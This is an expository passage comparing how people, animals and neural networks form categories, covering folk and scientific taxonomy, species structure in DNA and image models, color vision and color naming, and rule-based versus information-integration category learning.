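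The same difference appears among tree experts in the Chicago area, so it isn't simply one between Maya and Americans. Taxonomists expected the disease of the more diverse pair of trees to spread further 86% of the time, landscapers 71%, and park maintenance workers only 27%. Most maintenance workers expected a disease of two kinds of birch to spread further than one shared by a pine and a willow, because people plant birches widely and birches get sick easily. All three groups knew a great deal about trees, so the amount of knowledge can't explain the difference.

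In a 1997 study by Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran, landscapers grouped trees by their uses. Taxonomists and maintenance workers both grouped them by form, but they weighted particular features differently.

This variation is the baseline for any claim about non-human minds. A network that places foxes with cats, or bats with birds, differs from Michigan students but not from all people. A comparison with one group, usually students, can't show that a classification is outside the human range. Medin and Atran warn in *The Native Mind* that findings from the usual research participants in industrialized societies often don't hold for humanity as a whole.

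### Why a lungfish is closer to a cow than to a salmon

A lungfish has fins, scales and gills, lives in fresh water and can also breathe air. Nearly anyone would call it a fish, but it is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, because relatedness depends on how recently two lineages shared an ancestor. The lineage that led to salmon split from the one that led to lungfish and cows about 430 million years ago, and the lungfish and cow lineages split from each other about 20 million years later.

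The lungfish looks more like a salmon than like a cow because lungfish and salmon both kept features that the cow's ancestors lost. Sharing these older features doesn't show that two species are more closely related. Features that arose after the salmon lineage split off are better evidence. For example, a single bone joins a lungfish's front fin to its shoulder, and it corresponds to the bone in a cow's upper foreleg.

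A complete branch of the evolutionary tree consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. The smallest branch that contains both salmon and lungfish also contains cows, frogs, birds and people. "Fish" in the everyday sense excludes the last four, so it is not a complete branch. "Tree" is not one either, since an oak is more closely related to clover than to a pine. "Bird" and "mammal" name complete branches, at least for people who count bats as mammals. The life-form rank therefore mixes categories based on descent with categories based on a way of life.

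The two schemes lead to different predictions. Atran describes a rule biologists use when two species share a new property. Their best first guess is that every species in the smallest scientific group containing both also has it. A biologist who finds the same gene in a salmon and a lungfish would therefore guess that cows have it too, since that group includes cows. Someone reasoning from the everyday category "fish" would expect the gene in other fish but would have no reason to look for it in cows.

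For someone fishing, the everyday category is more useful. It predicts where the animal lives, how it moves and roughly how to catch it, while grouping the animal with the cow helps with none of these. Folk biology developed among people who had to live with the plants and animals around them. Atran argues that knowledge of relationships spanning hundreds of millions of years would have been of little use to them.

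### Whether several classifications can be equally real

The philosopher John Dupré concludes from cases like this that no single classification of organisms is the correct one. Organisms resemble and differ from one another in many real ways, and which resemblances matter depends on the purpose. Dupré points out that botanists long placed onions and garlic in the lily family, though gardeners don't count them as lilies. He sees no reason to call the gardeners' category a mistaken version of the botanists', since both follow real similarities among plants. He calls this view promiscuous realism. It is a form of realism because the similarities exist regardless of people's interests, which only determine which similarities they use.

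One objection is that this makes it too easy for a category to be real, since even animals whose English names begin with C have something in common. A stricter test is whether a category predicts properties that nobody used to form it. A name beginning with C predicts almost nothing else about an animal. A complete branch of the evolutionary tree predicts much more, because its members inherited thousands of features together, including many that no one has yet examined. On this view, several classifications may be real, but the evolutionary one has a special status because it predicts so much and explains why its predictions work.

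A weaker form of Dupré's case survives the test. "Fish" passes it too, since life in water shapes an animal's body, senses and breeding. Scientists also use categories that cut across descent. A researcher who studies how animals swim fast needs to group tuna with dolphins, because the two evolved similar body shapes independently. Grouping by descent predicts the widest range of properties, but another grouping can predict better for a particular question. Whether a non-human mind does well to put the dolphin with the tuna therefore depends on what it has to predict.

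### Distances between species in a DNA model

Neural networks can sort organisms using information that villagers don't have, such as DNA sequences. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from more than 100,000 species (Cowing, 2026, *With Evo 2, AI Can Model And Design The Genetic Code*). The task doesn't require the model to name species, but species differ in their DNA, so information about which species a sequence comes from helps to predict how it continues.

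Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) examines whether related species have similar embeddings inside the model. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, used more than 2,400 species of bacteria whose evolutionary tree biologists had already estimated. It measured the evolutionary distance between two species by adding up the lengths of the branches that connect them on the tree. These lengths reflect the number of mutations in 120 genes.

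Related species have similar genes, and similar inputs produce similar activity in any network, so a simple comparison could have been misleading. The researchers therefore chose stretches of DNA at random and separately for each species, so they rarely compared two versions of the same gene. They fed the model stretches of 4,000 letters, recorded the activity at one of its 32 layers over the last 2,000 letters, and averaged it for each species.

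The distances between these averages followed evolutionary distance. The relationship was clearest when the researchers connected each species to its nearest neighbors and measured the shortest route through the resulting network instead of the straight-line distance. Route length rose roughly in line with evolutionary distance, except at the largest distances, nearly all of which involved one group of bacteria with no cell walls and very small genomes.

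The researchers also looked for dimensions in which straight-line comparisons would be enough. They fitted ten dimensions to the known evolutionary distances, and similarity in those dimensions had a correlation of 0.98 with the distances, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For branches of the tree left out of the fitting, the correlation was about 0.9. This second figure is fairer because the fitting procedure was designed to match the tree. The route measurements were not fitted in this way, although the researchers had chosen the layer that best predicted a species' scientific group.

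The model may have learned simple patterns in DNA sequences rather than a family tree. Related bacteria tend to be similar in how often they use the letters G and C, for example, or in which of several equivalent three-letter codes they use most. Goodfire found that statistics on combinations of up to four letters predicted positions in the ten dimensions with a correlation of about 0.9. A model that recorded only these patterns would still arrange species roughly by descent, much as sorting people by accent would roughly sort them by where they grew up.

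A model could also match nearly all evolutionary distances well and still put the lungfish on the wrong branch of the tree. On the round dates above, the path from the lungfish back to its common ancestor with the cow and forward to the cow covers 820 million years, while the path from the lungfish to the salmon covers 860 million, only 5% more. The same problem may partly explain a result in *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning*, where existing protein models consistently failed to recover evolutionary trees, although they were good at predicting missing parts of a protein.

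It is also unclear whether Evo 2 uses the arrangement, because the researchers measured the positions of species but didn't alter them to see whether the model's predictions changed. Arcadia Science's *MSA-based pLMs encode evolutionary distance but don’t reliably exploit it* describes such a gap between encoding and using information in some protein models.

The arrangement probably extends beyond one network. Wu (2026), in *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome*, trained another model, GenomeOcean, on DNA from environmental samples and found that its embeddings corresponded closely to Evo 2's. This supports a common structure in DNA but doesn't show that either model represents evolutionary descent, because the embeddings would also correspond if both models had learned the same patterns of DNA letters.

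Evo 2 did not have to place related species close together to predict DNA letters. But if some of its training sequences carried taxonomic labels, it could have learned part of the arrangement from them. Goodfire's analysis alone therefore does not prove that a learner would discover the evolutionary tree from DNA without human classification.

### Traits and habitats in an image model

BioCLIP 2's training explicitly includes the human classification. Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained the model on 214 million images of organisms from about 952,000 scientific groups. The text paired with an image could include the organism's common name, its scientific name and its place in the scientific hierarchy from kingdom to species. Training pulled each image's embedding toward the embedding of its own text and pushed it away from the embeddings of other texts. Because related species share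 most of their hierarchy, this also tended to bring their embeddings together.

BioCLIP 2's embeddings separated freshwater fish from other fish, although no label stated whether a fish lived in fresh water. The separation grew as the researchers increased the training set from 1 million images to 214 million. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings to predict fish habitats was right 39.8% of the time, compared with 27.9% for one trained on embeddings from CLIP, a general image model. BioCLIP 2's embeddings of Darwin's finches, a group of birds from the Galápagos Islands, also lined up by beak size, while CLIP's did not.

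Gu and colleagues attribute these patterns to the hierarchy, because related species often have similar bodies and live in similar places. One of their experiments suggests that the hierarchy's higher ranks contributed little. When they trained a version on a smaller set of images using only scientific names, the habitat score fell by just 1.3%. But a scientific name begins with the genus, so even this version learned which species were close relatives.

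Common names may also have helped. Darwin's finches include the large, medium and small ground finch, and these names give much of the order that appeared in the embedding. BioCLIP 2 started from a version of CLIP already trained on captioned web images, so it did not have to learn what "large" means from finches. Both facts weaken the evidence that the model discovered beak size without labels.

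Differences within a species are better evidence, because the scientific hierarchy gives the same label to a chick and an adult, or to a male and a female. Young and adult animals became easier to tell apart as the training set grew, and so did males and females, even though training matched all images of a species to the same label.

Gu and colleagues explain this with a mathematical argument. Suppose one direction in the embedding separates robins from sparrows. If young robins differ from adult robins along that direction, some robins will lie closer to the sparrows, and training will correct this. If they differ in a perpendicular direction, they stay equally far from the sparrows, so training does little to remove the difference. Measurements agreed with this argument. With more training data, differences of age and sex became closer to perpendicular to differences between species. The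 general image model could already tell young from adult to some extent, so training on species labels strengthened an existing distinction.

An embedding of this kind has many dimensions, so it can place the otter near its relatives, the weasels, in some directions and near other aquatic animals in others. A person sorting cards has only one otter card and has to put it either with the weasels or by itself as a water animal.

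## Color: the same light sorted by people, monkeys, birds and machines

Living things belong to branches of a family tree whether or not anybody sorts them, but colors have no such history. Hues run from red through yellow, green and blue to purple and back to red without a break. According to Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026) in *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, people can tell apart between a thousand and two million colors, depending on the test, yet usually describe them with a few names.

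How many dimensions a visual system has is a separate question from where it draws the borders between color categories, though the two are easy to confuse. We can infer much about the dimensions from the receptors in the eye, but perhaps nothing about the borders, since two animals with identical eyes could divide the same colors differently, or not divide them at all.

### Three cone types and four

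Most people have three types of cone, the light-sensitive cells used for color vision. The types, commonly called blue, green and red, each respond best to a different range of wavelengths. A single cone's response varies only in strength, so one type can't distinguish dim light at the wavelength it responds to best from brighter light at another, and color vision depends on comparing the responses of different types.

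The three types of cone in the human eye reduce any light to three numbers. Two lights that produce the same three numbers look identical to a person even if they have no wavelengths in common. Computer screens rely on this. A screen has no yellow lights, so it shows a lemon by mixing red and green light in proportions that make the cones respond as they would to a real lemon.

The responses of three cone types give color three dimensions. One dimension is brightness, so colors of equal brightness fit on a flat map, usually a triangle with a corner for each cone type. Birds have a fourth cone type that responds to violet or ultraviolet light, so their map needs another dimension. *Hummingbird plumage color diversity exceeds the known gamut of all other birds* therefore plots feather colors in a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.

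The fourth cone type extends the visible spectrum into the ultraviolet and also allows more nonspectral colors, which no single wavelength can produce. People see purple, for example, when their blue and red cones respond strongly and their green cones, which lie between them in the spectrum, do not. Blue and red are the only pair of human cone types with another type between them. Adding an ultraviolet cone creates two more such pairs: ultraviolet and green, and ultraviolet and red. People see a mixture of ultraviolet and green light as plain green because their cones barely respond to ultraviolet.

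A bird could have the extra cone without using it this way, so Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues tested wild broad-tailed hummingbirds in the Rocky Mountains (*Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors*, 2020). One color of light marked a feeder with sugar water, and another marked a feeder with plain water. The birds learned to tell apart various nonspectral colors, including purple and mixtures of ultraviolet with red, green or yellow. Using about 3,300 measured colors of feathers and plants, the researchers also estimated that birds see many natural colors as nonspectral.

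The researchers stressed in the University of Maryland's *Hummingbirds See Colors Humans Can Only Imagine* that these colors are probably nothing special to a hummingbird. The experiment shows that the birds have a dimension of color vision that people lack, but not whether they treat "ultraviolet plus green" as a category.

### Twelve receptor types and coarse discrimination

Mantis shrimp show that extra types of color receptor need not add dimensions to color vision. Some species have 12 types, covering wavelengths from 300 to 720 nanometers (billionths of a meter). Yet Thoen and colleagues (2014), in *A different form of color vision in mantis shrimp*, found that mantis shrimp were surprisingly bad at telling similar colors apart. Wang and Marshall (2025), in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*, report that two wavelengths have to differ by 15 to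 25 nanometers before a mantis shrimp can distinguish them, compared with 5 to 20 for a honeybee and 1 to 8 for a person.

One possible explanation is that mantis shrimp identify a color by whichever of their 12 receptor types responds most strongly. In human vision, nerve cells respond to the difference between cone types, so even a small change in wavelength changes their response. To a mantis shrimp, wavelengths within the same receptor's range would look alike, so it would see a dozen categories of color with almost no sense of degree within them. Such a system could save time for an animal that has to strike quickly, according to Science News' *Mantis shrimp’s bizarre visual system may save brainpower*.

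Wang and Marshall tested whether mantis shrimp recognize a color only by which receptor it excites most. They trained the animals to take food from a colored cable tie and ignore gray ones, then changed the lighting. Under green light, a gray object reflects mostly green, so it excites the same receptors as a green object, and an animal that registered only its strongest receptor should have confused the two. The mantis shrimp still found the colored tie under green and red light, but they struggled under blue light, possibly because the blue tie stood out less from the gray ones.

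The results suggest that mantis shrimp sort colors by receptor, with some comparison between receptors. According to *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans*, they are unlikely to build a 12-dimensional color space, since no known task in nature requires one. The number of receptor types therefore limits how many dimensions of color an animal can use, but it may use fewer.

### Human color names on other animals' maps

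Even a color name that people agree on may not pick out a natural group in another animal's color vision. For *In the eye of the beholder*, Valenta, Bornbusch and colleagues (2021) showed photographs of 67 wild fruits to 786 people, who assigned each fruit one of ten color names. People mostly agreed, though the most common answer differed among speakers of six languages for 22% of the fruits. The researchers then calculated how the cones of a typical bird and of a dog, which has only two cone types, would respond to each fruit.

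Ten color names make 45 pairs. Fruits with one name differed reliably from fruits with the other in 18 pairs for the bird and nine for the dog. Red and green fruits, for example, were clearly separate for the bird but not for the dog. On the bird's map, the fruits people call red, yellow and green formed coherent clusters, but those they call orange, pink and white did not.

Some differences may be missing because few fruits had certain names. The calculation used only light between 400 and 700 nanometers, so it left out the ultraviolet, where birds and people differ most. It can show how far apart two fruits are on an animal's map, but not whether the animal draws a border between them.

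### Four monkeys and 64 colors

Macaque monkeys have nearly the same cones as people but no language, so if color categories come from the visual system alone, macaques should have the same ones as people. Earlier studies of monkeys disagreed. One found human-like categories in macaques, but its design made it easier to compare colors across a border than within a category. Another found a border between blue and green in people but not in baboons.

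In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) trained four macaques on a matching task. A monkey saw a colored disk for three quarters of a second and then, after a short gap, saw four disks. It got a reward only for looking at the one that exactly matched the first. The 64 colors had the same brightness and saturation and were evenly spaced in CIELUV, a standard color space designed to match human perception. The monkeys completed 209,456 trials.

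Mistakes in remembering colors can be evidence of color categories. If a monkey had a category centered on orange, it would remember slightly redder and slightly yellower colors as closer to orange than they were, and its mistakes about the central orange would lean neither way. People's mistakes follow this pattern around pink, orange, green and blue. The monkeys' average mistakes leaned toward only two colors, a peach and a teal, and all four animals showed evidence of the pattern. This first analysis suggested that macaques share two color categories.

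The monkey's mistakes could also come from the color space, because no color space matches perception perfectly. Suppose the colors around teal look more alike than their even spacing in CIELUV implies. A color at the edge of this region then has more look-alikes on the teal side than on the other, so the monkey's mistakes will fall mostly toward teal even if its memory isn't biased that way. Garside and colleagues simulated both a memory bias and an uneven color space, and could not tell them apart with their first analysis.

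Comparing mistakes between neighboring colors can help show whether a monkey's memory drifts toward teal or the colors just look alike to it. Suppose color B is closer to teal than color A. If memory drifts toward teal, the monkey will mistake A for B more often than B for A. If the two colors look alike, it will make both mistakes equally often. The researchers built a model of each explanation, with the same number of adjustable values, and a simpler model that included neither effect. They scored the models on a measure that rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity. Lower scores are better, and only scores within a row are comparable.

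| Choices made by | Neither | Category pull | Uneven color space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four macaques | 199,397 | 198,005 | 196,792 |
| People in an earlier experiment | 76,563 | 74,864 | 75,585 |

The uneven color space fits the macaques' results better than the category pull does, but the reverse is true for people. Garside and colleagues think that both influence people and that the uneven space accounts for everything the monkeys' results had in common.

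One monkey's mistakes also leaned toward pea green, and they were lopsided there in the way expected from a color category. The other monkeys did not share this category. The result shows that a monkey can form a color category without language and that the method can detect one. But this monkey had a small blind area from a brain lesion, so the researchers arranged the disks differently for it. That makes it a weak guide to how often macaques form such categories.

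Garside and colleagues suggest that language could turn private tendencies into shared categories. Some evidence from people supports a role for language. Xie and Alanwar (2026) write in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that Russian speakers, who have separate basic words for light and dark blue, distinguish those blues faster, but lose the advantage when they do a verbal task at the same time.

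Other evidence suggests that color categories can form without language. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) cites babies who could not yet speak but paid more attention when a color change crossed a border between human color categories. It also cites a patient who had trouble naming colors but could still categorize them. Neither case rules out the influence of language, because the babies were several months old and had already lived among people who use color names, and the patient may have learned the categories through language before losing the names.

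The monkey experiment can't isolate the effect of language either, because people and macaques also differ in other mental abilities. Its colors were all equally bright and saturated, which left out good reds and yellows, so the monkeys couldn't have shown a category centered on either.

### Why a fixed border may not be a category

Birds once seemed to provide clearer evidence of color categories. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to match colors to one of three samples. Researchers then introduced new colors and recorded the colors at which the pigeons switched from one sample to the next. When they repeated the experiment with different training colors, the pigeons switched at similar colors. If the pigeons had been choosing the nearest sample on an even scale, those switch points should have moved with the samples.

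The pigeons' borders could stay in place without any color categories if color appearance changes unevenly with wavelength. Suppose appearance changes by one unit every 10 nanometers, except between 545 and 555 nanometers, where it changes by ten units. The halfway point in appearance between samples at 500 and 600 nanometers is 550. Moving both samples up by 20 nanometers moves the halfway point by only two, to 552. The stable borders may therefore reflect the same kind of unevenness that Garside and colleagues found with the macaques.

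Jackdaws, small members of the crow family, raise a similar problem. In *Corvids optimize working memory by categorizing continuous stimuli* (Apostel, Panichello and colleagues, 2023), two jackdaws had to remember a color and then peck it on a wheel of 64 colors. One bird's answers drifted toward six colors and the other's toward seven, at similar places on the wheel. An earlier study with a comparable task found four such colors in people and one or three in individual monkeys. The jackdaws' errors grew when they had to wait longer or remember two colors. The screen was the same in every condition, so it can't explain the increase.

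The screen could still explain where some of the clusters lay. Its three kinds of light suit human cones, and colors evenly spaced on the wheel were unevenly spaced in wavelength. Lingstädt, Apostel and Rose (2025), in *Distribution of dominant wavelengths predicts jackdaw (Corvus monedula) color discrimination performance*, had two jackdaws judge whether pairs of similarly generated colors were the same or different. The birds did worst with greens and blues, where neighboring colors had the closest wavelengths. The number of clusters is also uncertain, because the 2023 experiment rewarded pecks up to three steps from the right color, which could have taught the birds to favor particular answers. Apostel and colleagues warn against comparing the number directly with results from monkeys and people.

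People's color borders aren't always fixed in this kind of task. Aizenman and colleagues turned the pigeon experiment into a virtual-reality game. Players held a blue saber and a green one and struck each approaching cube with the saber that better matched its stripe, about 55 times a minute. After finding each player's border between blue and green, the researchers removed a color from one end of the range, added one at the other end, and changed the sabers to match the new ends. The border moved with the range, but only part of the way. It would have moved all the way if players had simply matched the stripes to the sabers.

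The same thing happened between pink and purple, and even within a range of colors with no category border. Players were therefore adjusting to the colors they had recently seen. They could still name blue and green, so a border that moves in a fast matching task doesn't show that a person or animal lacks categories.

### Few names or accurate names

Unlike macaques, people need to tell each other which color they saw, and every vocabulary for doing so involves a compromise. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) treats color names as compressed messages. A speaker with a slightly fuzzy idea of a color says one word, and a listener must work out the color from that word.

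The account measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A vocabulary's complexity is the number of bits that a word carries about the speaker's idea. Its accuracy is the number of bits that the word carries about the color itself. The best vocabulary has the lowest value of

complexity − β × accuracy

where β sets how much accuracy is worth. Suppose people talk about only four colors, all equally common: crimson, scarlet, navy and cobalt. A speaker who has seen crimson gives it a probability of 80% and scarlet 20%, and is just as unsure between the two blues, but never confuses a red with a blue.

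| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | Score if β = 2 | Score if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One word for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| One word for crimson and navy, one for scarlet and cobalt | 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | −0.39 |
| A word for each color | 2 | 1.28 | −0.56 | −4.39 |

Both two-word vocabularies are equally complex, but the one that groups similar colors is far more accurate. Moving from two words to four adds one bit of complexity but only 0.28 bits of accuracy, because the speaker isn't sure which red it was. Two words are therefore best when β is 2, and four are best when β is 5.

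For each value of β, a computer can find the best vocabulary for the full range of colors. Together, these vocabularies set a limit that no vocabulary can beat. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that color names in human languages come close to this limit and often divide colors much as the computed vocabularies do. Changing β alone accounted for much of the difference between languages. As β rises, the best vocabulary changes in abrupt steps, which suggests how a language might gain new color categories over time.

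The calculation starts from a map of which colors people find similar. It helps explain why people with that map would choose compact categories and roughly where they would put them, but it doesn't explain the map. The same calculation on a hummingbird's map could give different categories that were just as efficient.

### What AI models call colors

Xie and Alanwar report that the color terms drawn from recent language models are near the same optimum as human vocabularies, although the models' categories for words in general lose fine distinctions that people keep.

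A model can name colors much as people do and still differ from them. In an older study, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), GPT-4 named colors from the codes that computers use to specify them. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance, its English names scored 0.59 against people's, while names from a separate group of people, tested in a laboratory, scored about 0.74. "Turquoise" was GPT-4's most common name for 46 of the test colors, compared with 15 for people.

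Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, can name a color they are shown. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) tested small ones in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*. On 111 typical colors, the models' names agreed with people's 83% to 100% of the time. On the full set of 330, which includes less typical colors, their names agreed with those from two mathematical models of human naming only 64% to 83% of the time.

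The researchers then showed the models 957 colors, 100 times each, without giving them a list of names. All the models used 21 terms in common, including green, blue and pink, and these 21 made up 68% of all answers. Their other terms varied. One model called a wide range of shades "blue", while another divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue".

Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest that the shared color terms reflect perceptual categories that emerge from training on images and text. But people wrote that text, so the models could all have learned the same terms from how people name colors. Changing the language model inside a vision-language system also affected the system's color names, independently of how it processed images. Agreement between these models and people is therefore poor evidence that any capable mind would develop human color categories.

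### Machines that never learned color names

Networks that develop their own color names provide a better test. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained networks to play a game in which one sends a message that another uses to identify a color. The resulting codes balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. When the researchers let messages vary continuously instead of using separate symbols, like words, the codes became more complex and less efficient.

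Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient color categories are a general property of communication with separate symbols and don't depend on human biology. Their conclusion is about how efficient the categories are, not where the borders between them fall. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) used a similar game in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, and gave networks colors as positions in a space modeled on human perception. Networks in such a game have no human words, but they start with a human measure of which colors are alike.

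De Vries and colleagues studied a network that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, without color names or anyone to communicate with. They left that training unchanged and added a new output layer, which learned to label a few narrow bands of color. They then moved the bands around the color circle, much as the pigeon researchers had changed their samples. The borders between labels mostly stayed where they were and divided the circle into about seven regions. Ten people did a similar matching task, and their borders largely agreed with the network's.

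Stable borders could again come from an uneven color space. But the researchers also trained a second network of the same design on the same photographs to distinguish natural scenes from artificial ones rather than recognize objects. It also had some stable borders, though they divided the colors in a much less human-like way. The photographs alone therefore can't explain the first network's borders, and learning to recognize objects must have contributed.

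This is the best evidence here that human-like color borders can arise without color names, but the training data still came from people. They chose the 1,000 kinds of object and took the photographs with cameras designed for human eyes. Each point in a photograph is stored as three numbers, for red, green and blue. A network trained on these photographs can't develop a category for ultraviolet plus green, because that mixture is stored as the same three numbers as plain green.

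## Learning new categories: people, monkeys, pigeons and other animals

Psychologists can reduce the influence of color names and other past experience by inventing categories that no learner has encountered before. They then teach the same categories to people and animals by rewarding correct answers, and see which ones each species learns easily.

### Two tasks that differ by a rotation

The main experiments use disks filled with black and white stripes. Each disk has two scores from 0 to 100, one for how fine its stripes are and one for how far they tilt. The learner sees one disk at a time, assigns it to category A or B, and finds out at once whether the answer was right.

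In the rule-based task, disks that score below 50 for fineness belong to category A and the rest belong to category B. Tilt makes no difference. For the information-integration task, the researchers rotate the whole arrangement by 45 degrees around the center of the map, so the learner has to combine fineness and tilt. Four sample disks show the effect:

| Disk | Fineness and tilt, rule-based task | Fineness and tilt, information-integration task |
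|---|---|---|
| First A | 40, 20 | 22, 36 |
| Second A | 40, 80 | 64, 78 |
| First B | 60, 20 | 36, 22 |
| Second B | 60, 80 | 78, 64 |

After the rotation, a disk belongs to category A if its tilt score is higher than its fineness score. People can't easily put this rule into words, because they see stripes rather than scores and have no everyday way to compare a tilt with a width. Someone who uses a single cutoff for fineness can sort at most three of these four disks correctly.

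The rotation leaves every straight-line distance unchanged. In both tasks, the first A disk is 20 units from the first B disk and 60 units from the second A disk. A learner that followed Shepard's curve over these distances would generalize from each disk to the same extent in both tasks, so it would learn them at the same rate. If a species learns the rule-based task faster, it probably favors single dimensions.

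This comparison assumes that the learner finds fineness and tilt about equally noticeable and that distance is measured in a straight line. If the learner instead adds the difference in fineness to the difference in tilt, the first A and B disks are 20 units apart in the rule-based task and 28 in the other. But a learner that does this already treats the two dimensions as special, which is what the experiment is meant to detect. With integral dimensions, such as the brightness and saturation of a color, the rotation should make no difference even to people.

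### People, monkeys and pigeons

Smith, Berg and colleagues (2012), in *Implicit and Explicit Categorization*, compared four species on these tasks. The people, macaques and capuchin monkeys learned both tasks, half starting with each one, while each pigeon learned only one. The table shows the share of correct answers late in training.

| Species | Learners | Period | Rule-based | Information-integration |
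|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | last 100 of 600 trials | 97% | 83% |
| Macaques | 6 | last 1,000 of 6,000 trials | 91% | 78% |
| Capuchins | 4 | end of training | 84% | 69% |
| Pigeons | 16 | last 10 sessions | 83% | 82% |

The number of training sessions is a better measure of how hard each task was than the pigeons' final scores, because the researchers stopped training each bird once it reached a set standard. On average, the pigeons needed 33.2 sessions for the rule-based task and 32.9 for the information-integration task. The rule-based average excludes a seventeenth pigeon that never learned the task, which makes the task look easier than it was. The birds came from two laboratories, in New Zealand and the United States, which had planned their experiments independently and got nearly identical results.

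The researchers also looked for the line on the map that best separated the disks each learner called A from those it called B. In the information-integration task, the ideal line is diagonal. The best-fitting line was diagonal for 11 of the 12 data sets from the New Zealand pigeons. For nine of the 60 people, it depended on only one dimension. These nine got 69.5% of the disks right, compared with 81.5% for the other people. One macaque also sorted by one dimension and three others came close, although they got less food as a result.

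The macaques' preference was clearest when they switched tasks. In the first 1,000 trials after the switch, those that moved to the rule-based task averaged 92%, compared with 65% for those that moved to the information-integration task.

A monkey could also do better on the rule-based task because it notices fineness more than tilt. To check this, the researchers gave a capuchin called Logan another rule-based task, in which only tilt mattered. He reached 93%, compared with 81% on the information-integration task, so he could single out either dimension.

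These results can't show which species learns best, because the people had instructions and the chance of a cash prize, while the monkeys had to work out the task from food pellet rewards. The paired tasks avoid this problem by comparing each species with itself.

### Rats and songbirds

Soto and Wasserman (2014), in *Mechanisms of object recognition*, report that neither rats nor pigeons show the primates' advantage on rule-based tasks, and they propose that rule-based category learning is a specialization of primates. Rats are more closely related to monkeys than to pigeons, so the rats' result suggests that the advantage arose after the rodent and primate lineages split. Tests of other kinds of rule have given mixed results in animals, according to *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*.

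Zebra finches, which are songbirds, fit this pattern less well. In *Mechanisms underlying speech sound discrimination and categorization in humans and zebra finches*, Burgering, ten Cate and Vroomen (2018) taught 36 finches and 60 people to sort computer-blended recordings of the words "wet" and "wit", spoken by men and women. Each learner had four training sounds, divided in one of four ways, with nine finches per division. Two divisions depended on one dimension each, either the vowel or the speaker's sex. A third was diagonal, as in the information-integration task. The fourth was an either-or pattern that grouped the male "wit" with the female "wet" and the female "wit" with the male "wet", so neither dimension was useful alone.

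The finches needed a median of 4,601 trials to learn the one-dimensional divisions and 7,576 to learn the other two. This difference was barely statistically significant, and the slower group included the either-or division, which is not a rotated version of the one-dimensional task. When the researchers compared all four divisions separately, they found no significant difference. The finch result is therefore weaker evidence of a preference for single dimensions than the primate results.

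The researchers also tested the finches on new sounds. A bird that had only memorized the training sounds should do worse on all new ones, while a bird that had learned to listen for the speaker's sex should do well on any voice that was clearly male or female. Most finches did best on the training sounds. But five of the nine birds that had learned to sort by the speaker's sex correctly sorted more than 75% of the new sounds that were clearly male or female. Only one of the nine vowel-trained birds passed 75% on clear new vowels.

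Burgering and colleagues conclude that finches rely mostly on memory for individual sounds, but that some can learn in a more rule-like way. They acknowledge that ordinary generalization from remembered sounds could produce the same pattern. Training the birds on only four sounds may also have encouraged them to memorize.

### One learning system or two

Smith and colleagues explain the difference between primates and pigeons with two learning systems. The first gradually links a response to each region of the map. It treats each disk as a whole, so it learns both tasks at the same rate. The second tests rules about single dimensions, such as "fine stripes mean B", and replaces rules that fail. In people, this system depends on working memory, which holds a small amount of information while a person uses it.

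On this account, people and monkeys have both systems, while pigeons have only the first, which may be older. The ancestors of capuchins and macaques separated about 40 million years ago, so a preference for single dimensions probably goes back at least that far. This preference can't depend on language, since monkeys have none.

A single system with adjustable attention could produce the same difference between the tasks. Suppose a learner compares each disk with the ones it remembers and can change how much weight it gives each dimension. In the rule-based task, it can learn to ignore tilt. Both A disks in the first table then have a score of 40 and both B disks have a score of 60, so the categories separate perfectly. In the information-integration task, ignoring tilt leaves the A disks with scores of 22 and 64 and the B disks with scores of 36 and 78, so the categories overlap. The learner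 would therefore find this task harder, even though it never formed a rule in either task. Pigeons might have the same system but adjust their attention more slowly.

The main reply comes from experiments that interfere with learning in people. Delaying feedback by a few seconds impairs learning of the information-integration task, but people learn the rule-based task normally even with a ten-second delay. Giving people less time to think about the feedback impairs the rule-based task but not the information-integration task. Difficulty can't explain both results, because the harder task should be easier to disrupt in both cases. Two systems can explain them if one needs immediate feedback to strengthen a link and the other needs time to reconsider a rule.

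People also tend to master rule-based tasks abruptly. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* aligned participants' records at the point where each person reached a set standard, and found that accuracy jumped suddenly there. A one-system account could explain the jump as a sudden shift of attention, but it would then come close to the view that people test rules. The argument doesn't extend to macaques, which had learned an earlier one-dimensional task over hundreds of trials without such a jump.

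Another argument is against the best-known one-system account, an exemplar model, in which learners rely on remembered examples. Such learners should be able to memorize a few exceptions. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, describe three macaques that learned two families of shapes, each with two exceptions that looked like members of the other family. One monkey still got the exceptions wrong after about 15,000 attempts, although the other two eventually learned them. The monkeys' difficulty is evidence against a system that relies only on stored examples, but not against every one-system account.

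Researchers have also tested whether learners can apply a category to disks from an untrained part of the map. People and macaques did so easily after rule-based training but struggled after information-integration training. When feedback came only at the end of each block of trials, people still applied their rule easily. Early results suggested that macaques were much less able to do so, so they may have only part of the human rule system.

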